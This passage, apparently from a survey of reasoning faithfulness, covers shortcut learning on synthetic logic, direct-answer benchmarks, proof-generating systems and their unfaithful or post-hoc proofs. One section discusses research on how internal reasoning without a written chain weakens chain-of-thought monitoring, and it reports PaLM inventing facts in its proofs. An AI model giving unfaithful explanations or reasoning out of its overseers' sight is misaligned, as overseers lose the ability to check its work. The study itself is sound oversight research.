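Both methods can generate any problem in SimpleLogic, and the same procedure correctly solves problems from either one. The methods differ only in how often they produce each kind of problem. Zhang and colleagues generated 560,000 problems with each method, trained a separate BERT model on each set, and tested both models on problems from both methods. They also trained a model on both sets combined and tested it on a slightly altered label-priority set, whose problems tend to have more alternative proofs.

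| Training data | Test data | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3% | 66.9% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
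| Both | Altered label-priority | 98.1% | 97.2% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

Each model is close to perfect on the kind of data it trained on and much worse on the other. The gap is clearest in the label-priority model, which gets 99% of six-step label-priority problems right but misses a third of the rule-priority problems that need only one rule. A network that had learned even one pass of forward chaining would not miss those. The rule-priority model does better on the other kind of data, solving 99.3% of two-step label-priority problems, so it may have learned a procedure that works for short proofs and relied on cues for longer ones.

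Zhang and colleagues identified some of the cues. Adding a rule to a rule base without negation never makes a provable statement unprovable, so statements are more likely to be true when there are more rules. In the rule-priority data, about half the queries are true when there are 38 rules, and 92.7% are true when there are 80. A model can therefore do well on long rule bases by counting the rules without reading them. More facts also make "true" more likely, while rules with many conditions make it less likely because they seldom apply.

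To check that BERT used the number of rules, the researchers built a second rule-priority set in which that number did not help predict the answer for rule bases of up to 80 rules. The original model's accuracy on six-step problems fell from 95.5% to 88.3% on this set. Training a new model on the balanced data raised accuracy on six-step label-priority problems from 57.3% to 68.1%, but the new model still got almost a third of them wrong.

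Removing every cue looks infeasible. Balancing the number of rules alone meant generating ten times as many problems as were kept. Cues also combine into stronger ones: 90.8% of queries are true when there are 15 facts, and 99.1% when the number of rules and the average rule length also take certain values. Balancing that one combination would take at least 55.6 times as much data, and there are countless others. These correlations follow from the logic itself, not from careless design.

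BERT is small by current standards, and these experiments can't show what a larger model learns from far more varied text, but they do help interpret a score like RuleTaker's 99%. The rule bases in RuleTaker's test sets are new, but they come from the same generator as the training data, so a model that relies on the generator's regularities will still score well. When Clark and colleagues deleted a necessary sentence, their model still answered "true" in a fifth of cases, which suggests that it relied on such regularities at least some of the time.

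### Where written steps helped in 2024

By 2024 researchers mostly used general-purpose language models, which can answer directly or write steps first, depending on the prompt. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) studied which tasks the steps make a difference on in *To CoT or not to CoT?*. They searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared the two ways of answering, with 1,218 comparisons in all.

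Written steps raised average performance by 14.2 percentage points in symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking an object), 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logical reasoning. Across these three groups, performance averaged 56.9 with steps and 45.5 without. Across all other tasks, it averaged 56.8 with steps and 56.1 without. Sprague and colleagues don't count this 0.7-point difference as a success, because a model does more computation when it writes steps, and a fair comparison would give the direct method the same amount.

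Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets gave much the same results. The largest gains from written steps were 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and 41.6 on MATH, which has harder ones. Gains were moderate on ContextHub, where the questions state formal logic in simple English, much as a rule base does. Written steps made almost no difference on common-sense or reading-comprehension questions. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, up to 95% of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's output.

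They also split the work on mathematical and logical problems into planning, which turns the question into equations or formal statements, and execution, which solves them. Written steps helped mostly with execution, as theory would lead us to expect, because each result there has to feed into the next. When a model supplied the plan, an ordinary solver program executed it better than models did with written steps.

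Writing steps brought no overall improvement on MuSiQue, even though it consists of multi-hop questions, where the answer to one part is needed to look up the next. So a model doesn't necessarily need to write out steps just because a question has several. It may do the steps internally, or fail for a reason that writing doesn't fix, such as not finding the right passage.

The meta-analysis covers models from 2024 and earlier, most of which wrote steps only when prompted. The division it found between tasks that need written steps and tasks that don't has since changed considerably.

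### Measuring direct answers in human time

*Think Fast* (June 2026) measures how much a model can do without a chain of thought, using 43 benchmarks with over 30,000 questions. Most of the questions ask for a single short answer, which the model must produce in one pass. Each question has an estimate of how long it would take a person, which puts tasks as different as arithmetic, chess puzzles and spotting sabotage in code on one scale. The method allows for error in these estimates.

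The result is a 50% time horizon, the human time at which the model answers half the questions correctly after a correction for guessing. It comes from fitting a curve of the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = a · log(t / h),

where p is the chance of a correct answer, t is the time a person needs and h is the horizon. The slope a is negative, because success becomes less likely as questions take people longer. When t equals h, the right side is zero and p is one half.

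GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026, had a horizon of just over three minutes, with a wide 95% confidence interval from under one minute to about an hour. Across successive models, the horizon had doubled about once a year. On n-hop lookup, a task where the model has to follow a series of links from one item to the next, GPT-5.5 got 63% right.

In September 2026 evaluators ran OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, on 37 of these benchmarks and checked that it used no hidden reasoning tokens on any question. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 and scored 19.5 points higher on average.

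| Benchmark, answered without a chain | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a series of links (n-hop lookup) | 63% | 100% |
| Grade-school maths | 84% | 97% |
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Logic puzzles | 3% | 35% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (a number puzzle) | 3% | 15% |

Astra hardly needs written steps for grade-school maths, where Sprague and colleagues had found the largest benefit from them two years earlier. The n-hop result is more relevant to rule bases, because following links is like chaining rules that have one condition each. Astra made no errors at up to ten links, twice RuleTaker's maximum depth. It remains weak at Sudoku and KenKen, where a solver often has to try a possibility, find that it fails and go back. Backward chaining needs the same kind of search when a rule base has several candidate rules.

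These scores were hard to convert into a time horizon because Astra got at least 98% on ten benchmarks, and scores that high don't show where a model would start to fail. The curve fitted to the 31 short-answer benchmarks gives a horizon of 2.5 hours, with a confidence interval that starts at 13 minutes and has no useful upper end. The fitted slope is so shallow (−0.276) that the curve predicts Astra's success rate would already fall to 80% on questions that take a person one minute.

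The evaluators tried two ways to correct the estimate. Leaving out the benchmarks with too little variation gave a horizon of 9.2 minutes, which is probably too low because it discards the benchmarks on which Astra does best. They also added ten hypothetical benchmarks with questions of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would answer none of them correctly, which gave about 19 minutes. From these results, they estimated that the horizon is between 8 minutes and 1 hour, and most likely between 15 and 40 minutes.

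The estimate depends heavily on the assumption of zero success. With three imaginary benchmarks starting at four hours, instead of ten, it rises to 43 minutes and the interval extends to five hours. Critics of the method objected that Astra might well solve some direct questions that take people several hours, and that its success doesn't fall steadily with human time. The lower end of the estimate is more reliable. If the time doubled every year, going from three minutes to eight would have taken almost a year and a half, and reaching 15 to 40 minutes would have taken between two and four years.

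### Questions with several hops

A benchmark average may not show how many dependent steps a model can complete. A smaller test examined this more closely by comparing Astra with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 newly written questions. The prompts told both models to answer immediately, and the interface again reported no reasoning tokens. Each model answered every question at least 20 times.

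Several questions were versions of one another with more or fewer hops. For the shortest, the model has to recall which inventor gave Belgrade's airport its name, count the letters in his surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. Astra always got this right, and Sol did in 30% of attempts. Astra's accuracy fell to 70% when the question described Belgrade as the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube instead of naming it. It fell to 62% when the question also described the Danube as the longest river through Ulm, and to 20% when Ulm was in turn described as Albert Einstein's birthplace. Sol's accuracy was at most 4% on these three longer versions.

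Astra's limit in this test was roughly four or five hops when some of the facts were rare, compared with two or three for Sol. The questions were new, so Astra can't simply have memorised the answers. It might still skip a hop where its training text links two distant items directly, and 24 handmade questions are too few to measure the limit precisely. But accuracy fell steadily as hops were added, as we would expect if the model works through most of them internally.

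Someone who knew the facts could answer the hardest version in about two minutes, well within the time horizon estimated for Astra, yet Astra usually got it wrong. Human time measures all effort, including calculation that a model can do in parallel, while hops measure how many results have to build on one another.

### Better prediction and better direct answers

Part of the reason for the improvement seems to lie in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text before any further training. Perplexity measures how well it does this. For a text of N tokens, log-perplexity is the average surprise per token,

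−(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better.

Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without a chain of thought, and that some architectural changes also help. They wanted to know whether people can supervise a model by reading its chain. They consider the ability to reason without a chain an imperfect proxy for this, but still conclude that chains will become less useful for supervision as models become more intelligent.

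Perplexity has been falling fast. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's internal measurements of it and proposed it as a common yardstick for AI developers. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined the figures for 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same text from OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. If the link between perplexity and direct answers holds, Astra's jump is to be expected, and more such jumps are likely.

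The link is a correlation, however, and models with lower perplexity also tend to differ in size, data and design. draganover (2026) argues in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* that better perplexity consistently brings better ability without a chain of thought, and that architecture can add to it. The post cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer. Looping adds sequential steps and might also give Astra several chances to recall a fact. Nobody outside OpenAI can yet say how much of the gain comes from looping and how much from better prediction. draganover calls on all the leading developers to publish how perplexity relates to ability without a chain of thought in their models.

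### What a high direct score implies

Suppose a model gets 92% of a test right when it writes steps and 90% when it answers directly. It must get at least 82% of the questions right both ways, and between 2% and 10% right only with the steps, so it doesn't need the steps to answer most of the test correctly. That minimum of 2% rises to an average of 11.4% for the symbolic, mathematical and logical tasks in the figures Sprague and colleagues collected, where accuracy was 56.9% with steps and 45.5% without.

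A model that can answer a question directly could write a post-hoc chain for it, but doesn't necessarily do so. If the prompt calls for steps instead of an immediate answer, the model's layers have to produce the next word of a proof, and the model may not compute the answer until it has written that Anne is rough. Similarly, people who can add two numbers in their heads sometimes work out the sum on paper and give that result.

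A high direct score also doesn't show how the model gets its answers. A network like the one Zhang and colleagues constructed would do forward chaining in its layers, and a proof it wrote afterwards could faithfully describe that process. A network that counts rules could reach the same answers on most of the test, but if it wrote the same proof, the proof would be valid and yet unfaithful.

Low scores on direct answers can also be misleading, because they depend on how the test is set up. When the evaluators added 500 counting tokens to the competition maths questions, Astra's accuracy without written steps rose from 77% to about 89%. Some questions that seem to need written steps may therefore need only more computation.

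## Models trained to output a proof with the answer

A high score on direct answers doesn't show how a model reached them. Between 2020 and 2022, several groups responded by training models on the RuleTaker data to output a proof as well as an answer. These models are small and specialised by today's standards but useful for studying faithfulness. Their builders fixed which part of each system feeds into which, so we can often tell from the design alone whether the proof could have influenced the answer.

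### Predicting the whole proof at once

Saha, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), in *PROVER*, built the first of these systems on top of RoBERTa, the same network that Clark and colleagues had used. RoBERTa reads the rule base and the statement and outputs a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and one for the input as a whole. Three classifiers then work from these vectors side by side:

- The answer classifier takes the whole-input vector and outputs true or false.
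- The node classifier averages the vectors of the tokens in each fact or rule and decides whether that sentence belongs in the proof.
- The edge classifier takes a pair of sentences and decides whether one feeds into the other.

For "Anne is quiet", the correct nodes are F1, F2, R1 and R2, and the correct edges run from F1 and F2 to R1 and from R1 to R2. Intermediate conclusions such as "Anne is rough" do not appear in the graph. An optimisation program makes the final choice of edges, selecting the set with the best total score that connects all the chosen nodes and contains no impossible link, such as one from a rule to a stated fact.

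PRover therefore produces its answer and its proof in parallel, and neither output feeds into the other. They share only the encoder, so this is the common-cause pattern by design. The proof classifiers are also not needed for accurate answers. PRover answered 99.3% of the test questions correctly, and Clark and colleagues' model, which has only the answer classifier, answered 99.2% correctly.

Saha and colleagues mention the alternative of making the answer depend on the predicted proof. They argue that PRover's outputs are consistent anyway, because the share of questions with a correct proof (87.1%) equals the share with both a correct proof and a correct answer. This is weak evidence, because 99.3% of the answers are correct, so at most 0.7% of the questions could combine a correct proof with a wrong answer, regardless of how the model produced them.

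A less accurate version of PRover gives a better test. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Graph Reasoning for Natural Proof Generation*, trained it on only 1,000 questions. It got 28.0% of the proofs right, and its answer accuracy of 51.3% was close to guessing. The proof and the answer were both right in 15.0% of cases. So even when its proof was correct, its answer was right only about 54% of the time (15.0 / 28.0), which means it had learned to find some proofs without being able to use them to answer the questions.

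Their own system, PRoBr, tries to connect the two outputs. It first predicts the nodes and edges, then chooses the answer a with the highest probability given that proof:

p(a | v, e) ∝ Φ(a) · ∏ᵢ Φᵢ(vᵢ, a) · ∏ᵢⱼ Φᵢⱼ(vᵢ, vⱼ, eᵢⱼ, a).

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is in the predicted proof and 0 if not, eᵢⱼ is 1 if the proof has an edge from sentence i to sentence j, and each Φ is a score from a small network. Changing the predicted proof changes the second and third factors, so it can change the answer.

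PRoBr is an example of full connection, because the input can also affect the answer without going through the proof. The first factor depends on the whole-input vector, not on the proof. The other factors also use RoBERTa's vectors for the sentences, which RoBERTa computed while processing the statement and the entire rule base.

Training may even teach PRoBr to answer correctly despite a wrong proof, because it has to give the correct label from its own predicted proof, even when that proof is wrong. Sun and colleagues tried substituting the correct proofs during training, but the answers did not improve.

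### Writing the proof as text

ProofWriter, the system that Tafjord and colleagues released with their dataset, generates text instead of classifying sentences. It uses T5, a transformer that reads one text and writes another from left to right. ProofWriter has two forms, which differ in what the answer can depend on.

The all-at-once form reads the rule base and the statement and writes the answer and proof in a single output. For "Anne is quiet", it would write "True", followed by a coded proof that names the sentences and spells out the intermediate conclusions. The label is therefore fixed before the model writes any of the proof. Tafjord and colleagues describe these proofs as post hoc and say that they may not reflect steps the model would actually take.

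To address this, they turned each step of a proof into a separate question. If the proof used F1, F2 and R1 to conclude that Anne is rough, they gave the model only those three sentences and asked whether Anne is rough. When the proofs were no deeper than those in training, almost all the correct ones passed this check. For a model trained on proofs of up to three steps, 27.4% of the five-step proofs were correct under the closed-world assumption, but only 13.8% were both correct and passed the check. Passing means that the model reaches the same conclusion for each step when given only the sentences that step uses. The model could still have chosen its original answer without using any of the steps.

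The iterative form works by forward chaining. Given the rule base, T5 generates one new conclusion that follows from a single rule, along with the sentences that support it. A program adds the conclusion to the rule base and runs T5 again, until T5 outputs "None". For Anne and Bob, this should yield "Anne is rough", "Bob is kind" and "Anne is quiet". The program searches the list for the statement or its negation only after T5 has finished, and sets the label accordingly.

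In this form, the answer does depend on written steps. If T5 never writes "Anne is rough", it has to skip a step to reach "Anne is quiet", and if it never writes "Anne is quiet", the program cannot return "true" for it. Tafjord and colleagues conclude that the resulting proofs are faithful by definition. That is true of the sequence of conclusions, but not necessarily of the reasoning within each step. *FaiRR* (Sanyal, Singh and Ren, 2022) points out that T5 writes the conclusion first and the supporting sentences after it. Each step is therefore a predict-then-explain output, and the supporting sentences could be a post hoc justification even though the final answer depends on the conclusions.

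The iterative form generalized much better to unfamiliar material. On the hand-written rule bases about birds and circuits, it got 97.0% of the answers and 97.0% of the proofs right, compared with 85.5% and 84.5% for the all-at-once form. The iterative form's main drawback is that it derives everything it can before it takes the question into account.

### Writing sub-questions backward from the goal

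EVR avoids that waste by starting from the statement. Liang, Bethard and Surdeanu (2021), in *Explainable Multi-hop Verbal Reasoning Through Internal Monologue*, modelled it on the General Problem Solver, a program from 1959 that replaced a goal with simpler goals until it reached something it already had. EVR writes its goals in English with a small version of T5, and an ordinary program keeps track of them. (LAMBADA, a later system, applies backward chaining with a general-purpose language model.)

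For "Anne is quiet", EVR would proceed roughly as follows:

1. It writes that it wants to judge whether the facts or the rules can prove "Anne is quiet".
2. It goes through the facts in small groups and finds none that confirms the statement.
3. It goes through the rules in the same way and writes that, according to R2, it needs to prove "Anne is rough".
4. It repeats the procedure for the new goal. R1 leads to "Anne is kind" and "Anne is cold", and the facts confirm both.
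5. The program combines the results of these checks with AND and OR, which gives "true".

The program computes the answer last, from the results of the sub-questions. One of EVR's failures shows that the answer depends on the sub-goals T5 generates. A version trained on the deepest questions scored only 61.6% on the hand-written rule bases. Its training examples all had at least seven facts, too many for one group of five, so T5 had learned to always generate a request for a second group. It did so even for rule bases with only three facts, where no second group existed, and the program failed. When Liang and colleagues trained the parts that generate such sub-goals on shallower data, the score rose to 93.6%.

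Because of this dependence, the version trained on all depths answered 86.2% of five-step questions correctly, compared with 99.3% for PRover. Each question also requires many runs of T5, and evaluating about 20,000 questions took around 84 hours on one graphics card. However, the best version trained on questions of at most one step still answered 97.9% of the five-step questions correctly, because it only has to take one step at a time.

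### Iterative Backward Reasoning

Qu, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Proof Generation via Iterative Backward Reasoning*, kept the backward direction but dropped the written sub-questions. Their system, IBR, builds the proof by selecting sentences from the rule base one at a time, which makes it up to 119.5 times faster than EVR. It runs on "Anne is quiet" like this:

1. **Encoder.** RoBERTa reads the statement together with F1 to F3 and R1 to R4. As in PRover, it outputs a vector for each token and one for the whole input.
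2. **Answer and strategy.** Two classifiers read the whole-input vector. One chooses between true and false, and here it should output "true". The other chooses between "proof", for statements that the rule base proves or disproves, and "fail-proof", for statements that it does neither for. Here it should choose "proof". Both classifiers run only once.
3. **First link.** The path starts with the statement alone, so the statement is the first parent node. The candidates for its child are all the facts and rules, a special node for negation as failure, and a stop node called END. IBR should choose R2, which concludes "quiet".
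4. **Second link.** IBR now has to choose a parent from the two nodes on the path. R2 still needs support, so it should choose R2, and then R1 as the child.
5. **The facts.** R1 has two conditions. IBR should choose it as the parent twice, adding F1 once and F2 once.
6. **Stop.** Nothing is missing any more, so IBR should choose END as the next child.
7. **Reversal.** IBR removes the statement from the path and turns every link around. The links from R2 to R1 and from R1 to F1 and F2 become a proof that runs from F1 and F2 to R1, and from R1 to R2.

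To choose a parent, IBR gives each node on the path a weight:

weights = softmax(f(h) g(H)ᵀ / √d).

Here h is a vector that summarises the path so far, H contains the vectors of the nodes on that path, f and g are learned linear functions, and d is the dimension of h. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add to one, and the node with the highest weight becomes the parent. IBR chooses the child with the same formula, except that H contains the vectors of the candidates and h also includes the chosen parent. IBR keeps the eight best partial paths at each step and outputs the best complete one.

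For "Anne is smart", the strategy classifier should choose "fail-proof". In such cases the dataset records the failed search, normally as a chain of rules without branches. IBR therefore always extends the path from its last node and excludes the facts from the candidates. The path for "Anne is smart" should contain only R4.

The answer is final after step 2, before IBR adds any rule to the path, so the backward proof cannot have caused it. The answer label doesn't influence the proof either, since only the strategy label affects how IBR builds the path.

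An ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what changes, supports the view that predicting the answer and building the proof are separate tasks. When Qu and colleagues trained IBR without the answer task, it got 93.7% of the proofs right, compared with 93.5% for the full system. They report that their main results vary by about one point, so the proof builder learned just as well without the answer task.

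Qu and colleagues call IBR more interpretable than PRover and PRoBr because a person can follow the choice of each node. That is true of how IBR builds its proof, but the answer comes from a classifier that is no easier to follow than the original RuleTaker model. IBR could produce the same backward steps whether that classifier relies on real inference or on a shortcut.

### Right answers without a matching proof

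The same test set contains 2,003 questions at depth 5, and four of these systems trained on questions up to that depth. Subtracting the share of questions with both the answer and the proof right from the share with the answer right gives the share of questions answered correctly without a matching proof.

| System | What it produces first | Answer right | Answer and proof both right | Difference (points) |
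|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRover | Both in parallel | 99.3% | 65.1% | 34.2 |
| PRoBr | Proof | 100% | 72.2% | 27.8 |
| IBR | Answer | 99.6% | 81.6% | 18.0 |
| ProofWriter, all at once | Answer | 99.3% | 86.4% | 12.9 |

At depth 0, the difference between answer accuracy and proof accuracy is only 1.6 points for PRover and 0.5 for IBR. On deeper questions, the proofs get much worse while the answers stay close to perfect.

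The gap between answer accuracy and proof accuracy widens when the test questions are deeper than those in training. Sun and colleagues trained PRoBr only on questions of up to one step and tested it on all depths. It got 97.7% of the answers right but only 63.9% of the proofs. PRover, with the same training, got 73.7% of the answers and 63.8% of the proofs right, so PRoBr's 24-point advantage in answers came with almost no improvement in proofs.

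Answers can even get better as proofs get worse. On the hardest set of circuit questions, PRoBr got more answers right than PRover (95.6% against 84.8%) but fewer proofs (77.7% against 80.6%). Tafjord and colleagues found a similar reversal between two sizes of the all-at-once ProofWriter, which they trained on proofs of up to three steps and tested on five-step questions under the closed-world assumption. The version with 770 million parameters got 92.3% of the answers and 12.4% of the proofs right, while the version with 11 billion got 72.9% and 27.4%.

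These figures limit how many answers could have come from a correct printed proof. For PRover at depth 5, the limit is 65.1%. The model must have reached its other correct answers in some other way, perhaps through a flawed proof, a valid proof that the dataset doesn't record, or no proof at all.

We cannot tell which from the gap, partly because the scoring is strict. A proof with one extra sentence counts as wrong, though Qu and colleagues note that a path longer than the best one can still derive the answer. Near misses are also common. PRover gets about six of the seven edges right in an average five-step proof. When it picks the wrong set of sentences at this depth, it has only left sentences out in 42% of cases and only added them in 25%. An extra sentence may do no harm, and a proof that lacks one fact may still point to the correct label.

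A gap between answer accuracy and proof accuracy does not imply that the proofs are unfaithful, and EVR is the clearest example. On the 1,934 five-step questions that have a proof, EVR got 88.3% of the answers and 68.8% of the proofs right, a gap of 19.5 points. IBR's gap on the same questions was smaller, at 16 points, even though IBR fixes its answers before it starts on the proof, while EVR computes its answers from its sub-questions. On questions without a proof, EVR answered 99.4% correctly but scored zero on proofs because it cannot produce the failed search that the dataset requires.

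A small gap is not evidence that a model used its proof, either. The all-at-once ProofWriter has the smallest gap in the table, yet it writes its answer before its proof. A system with two unconnected components, one for answers and one for proofs, would also have a small gap if both were good.

### Same proof, different conclusion

Sanyal and colleagues tested the iterative form of ProofWriter by changing its input, after noticing that its proofs get worse faster than its answers as depth increases. For a model trained on up to three steps, the share of correct proofs fell from 93.4% at depth 4 to 82.3% at depth 5, while answer accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 96.5%. They took this as a sign that the answers might not depend on the proofs. But a program reads the answers off the list of conclusions, so the conclusions must mostly have been right. The errors more likely came from the citations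 attached to them.

To examine the link between citation and conclusion, they replaced the names in the rule bases with names that ProofWriter had not seen in training and picked out cases where it made mistakes. They deleted every sentence that was irrelevant to the inference, then put sentences back step by step. Their clearest example starts with two sentences:

- If someone is blue then they are quiet.
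- Chris is blue.

ProofWriter concluded "Chris is quiet" and cited the rule and "Chris is blue", which is correct. After the researchers added "Steve is blue", ProofWriter concluded "Dave is quiet" and still cited the same two sentences. The name Dave does not appear in the rule base, although it does occur in the original RuleTaker data.

If ProofWriter had derived its conclusion from the cited sentences alone, the extra sentence could not have changed it. Something outside the cited proof must have affected the conclusion, either the extra sentence itself or a pattern learned in training that the sentence triggered. Sanyal and colleagues infer that, with larger rule bases, ProofWriter does not reliably select its premises first and then reason from them. In their own system, FaiRR, the component that writes the conclusion receives only the selected rule and facts.

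The test is a case study, so it doesn't estimate how often this happens. The cases were already errors, and the unfamiliar names make them unusual. On the full set of renamed rule bases, ProofWriter still got 89.6% of the answers right, down from 99.8% with the original names. Of the three examples that Sanyal and colleagues print in full, only the one about Chris keeps the same citation while the conclusion changes. In another, about an artist and a grandmother, ProofWriter cites a different fact after the additions. In the third, the longer rule base lacks the fact "Bob is young", which the original inference needed, so the added sentences aren't the only difference. Still, the example about Chris refutes the claim that these proofs are faithful by definition, at least for the citations within each step.

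## Backward chaining run as a program around a language model

EVR needed training on rule bases before it could write sub-goals. By 2022, large language models could learn a small task from a few worked examples in the prompt. *LAMBADA* (Kazemi, Kim and colleagues, 2022) used this ability to do backward chaining with PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, without training it on rule bases. An ordinary program runs the search, and PaLM does only the small language tasks that each step requires.

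### The modules and the loop

LAMBADA has four modules, each made of one or two prompts with worked examples.

- **Fact Check** looks for a fact that settles the goal. One prompt picks the most relevant fact, and a second decides whether it proves the goal, contradicts it or does neither. If it does neither, the program removes that fact and tries once more.
- **Rule Selection** finds the rules whose conclusion matches the goal. One prompt lists what each rule concludes, which is necessary only once per rule base, and another compares the goal with that list.
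- **Goal Decomposition** takes the goal and one rule and writes the rule's conditions as new goals.
- **Sign Agreement** checks whether the goal and the rule's conclusion are both positive or both negated.

For a goal and a depth limit D, the program does the following:

1. Run Fact Check. If a fact settles the goal, return "proved" or "disproved".
2. If D is 0, return "unknown".
3. Run Rule Selection and sort the selected rules by length, shortest first, because short rules tend to have fewer conditions.
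4. Take the first rule, run Goal Decomposition, and apply this whole procedure to each new goal with the limit D − 1. If any of them does not come back "proved", move on to the next rule.
5. If all the new goals come back "proved", run Sign Agreement. Return "proved" if the signs match and "disproved" if they don't.
6. If no rule works, return "unknown".

The program also caches earlier results. If it proved a goal with a limit of 2, it can reuse that result at any higher limit, but it can reuse an "unknown" only at lower limits. To avoid loops, it tracks the goals on the current path. Suppose the rule base about Anne also contained "Quiet people are rough". While proving "Anne is quiet", LAMBADA would need to prove "Anne is rough" and would try the new rule before R1, because the new rule is shorter. That rule requires "Anne is quiet", which is already on the path, so the program would drop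 that branch and go on to R1.

### Two searches, call by call

With a depth limit of 5, and if PaLM makes no mistakes, the search for "Anne is quiet" takes ten module calls.

| | Module | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fact Check | Anne is quiet | No fact settles it |
| 2 | Rule Selection | Anne is quiet | R2 (rough people are quiet) |
| 3 | Goal Decomposition | R2 | Anne is rough |
| 4 | Fact Check | Anne is rough | No fact settles it |
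| 5 | Rule Selection | Anne is rough | R1 (kind and cold people are rough) |
| 6 | Goal Decomposition | R1 | Anne is kind; Anne is cold |
| 7 | Fact Check | Anne is kind | Proved by F1 |
| 8 | Fact Check | Anne is cold | Proved by F2 |
| 9 | Sign Agreement | R1, Anne is rough | Signs match: proved |
| 10 | Sign Agreement | R2, Anne is quiet | Signs match: proved |

These ten calls require at least 19 prompts, since a failed Fact Check takes four and a successful one takes at least two. A chain of thought takes one prompt. With a depth limit of 1, the program would stop after call 4 and return "unknown", even though the statement has a proof.

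For "Anne is smart", Fact Check fails, Rule Selection returns R4, and Goal Decomposition gives "Anne is quiet" and "Anne is young". The first goal takes the ten calls above. For the second, Fact Check will probably pick F3, "Bob is young", as the closest match, and the model has to recognise in the second prompt that this fact is not about Anne. Rule Selection then finds no rule that concludes "young", so the goal is "unknown" and R4 fails. No other rule concludes "smart", so the final result is "unknown". If R4 had listed "young" before "quiet", the search would have failed on "young" first and skipped the ten calls for "quiet".

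"Unknown" is the correct label under the open-world assumption. For datasets with only two labels, Kazemi and colleagues count "unknown" as "disproved". This favors the system, because a search that fails by mistake is still marked correct whenever the right label is "disproved".

### What each direction costs

Kazemi and colleagues argue that forward search suffers from a combinatorial explosion. To derive "Anne is rough", a model has to pick out F1, F2 and R1 together. In a rule base of 20 sentences, there are

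C(20, 3) = (20 · 19 · 18) / (3 · 2 · 1) = 1,140

ways to choose three. A backward step only compares one goal with each rule, so ten rules mean ten comparisons. Forward search also adds each conclusion to the list, so a rule base of n sentences has n + k − 1 by the k-th inference.

The explosion is not a property of forward chaining itself. A conventional program never tries out subsets. It gives each rule a counter for the conditions that still lack support, and whenever it derives a fact, it lowers the counter of every rule with that condition. The counter for Anne's copy of R1 starts at 2, drops to 1 with "Anne is kind" and reaches 0 with "Anne is cold", at which point the program concludes that Anne is rough. It crosses off each condition at most once, so on propositional rules the running time grows only linearly with the length of the rule base. (Rules about people in general need one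 copy per name first.)

Backward search can be slower than forward search if it has no cache. If a goal needs two conditions, each of which needs the same third goal, and this pattern repeats ten times, the search reaches the bottom goal 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times. With a cache, it works out the bottom goal once. A search without loop detection or a depth limit may never finish.

With good bookkeeping, neither search direction causes a combinatorial explosion on these rule bases. Backward search avoids deriving irrelevant conclusions, such as that Bob is kind, but once forward search has finished, the program can answer every question about the rule base by look-up.

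The figure of 1,140 applies when a language model must select a rule and all its facts from a list at once. Selection-Inference, the forward system that Kazemi and colleagues used for comparison, alternates between selecting sentences and drawing a conclusion from them. It selects the sentences one by one, which avoids the large search but leaves no way to undo a bad first choice. Backward search requires a simpler kind of selection, but PaLM still had difficulty with it. When Kazemi and colleagues tested the modules separately, Rule Selection was the least accurate. With a version of PaLM about a ninth of the size, Rule Selection and Fact Check got much worse, while the other two modules, which don't search a list, did not.

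### Results with PaLM

Kazemi and colleagues tested LAMBADA on ProofWriter under the open-world assumption, the reworded ParaRules, and PrOntoQA, a synthetic dataset in which many reasoning paths do not lead to the answer.

| Dataset | Gain over chain of thought | Gain over Selection-Inference |
|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter with "unknown", depth 5 | 44% | 56% |
| PrOntoQA, depth 5 | 37% | 113% |
| ParaRules | 43% | Not tested |

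These are relative gains, so 44% could mean a rise from 50% to 72% of questions answered correctly. When the researchers removed the "unknown" questions from ProofWriter, chain of thought became competitive, and its accuracy hardly fell with depth. One reason is that an unprovable statement has no natural chain of thought. A model has to write that no proof exists without having searched systematically for one, whereas LAMBADA returns "unknown" when its search ends without an answer.

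LAMBADA also needed fewer model calls than Selection-Inference, by a factor of 3.8 at depth 1 and 11.8 at depth 5. Part of this gap comes from Selection-Inference running for a fixed number of rounds, not from the direction of search. Selection-Inference also repeats inferences. Among questions where it missed an existing proof, its five inferences were all different only 29% of the time and all the same 7% of the time.

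To find out why chain of thought did so well without the "unknown" questions, the researchers hand-checked its proofs for 50 depth-5 questions that it had answered correctly. Only 28% of the proofs were correct, while LAMBADA's proofs were mostly correct in a similar check. In 48% of the cases, PaLM had made up a fact or a rule. When asked whether the bear likes the cow, for example, it wrote that this was one of the given facts, but it was only the conclusion of one of the rules.

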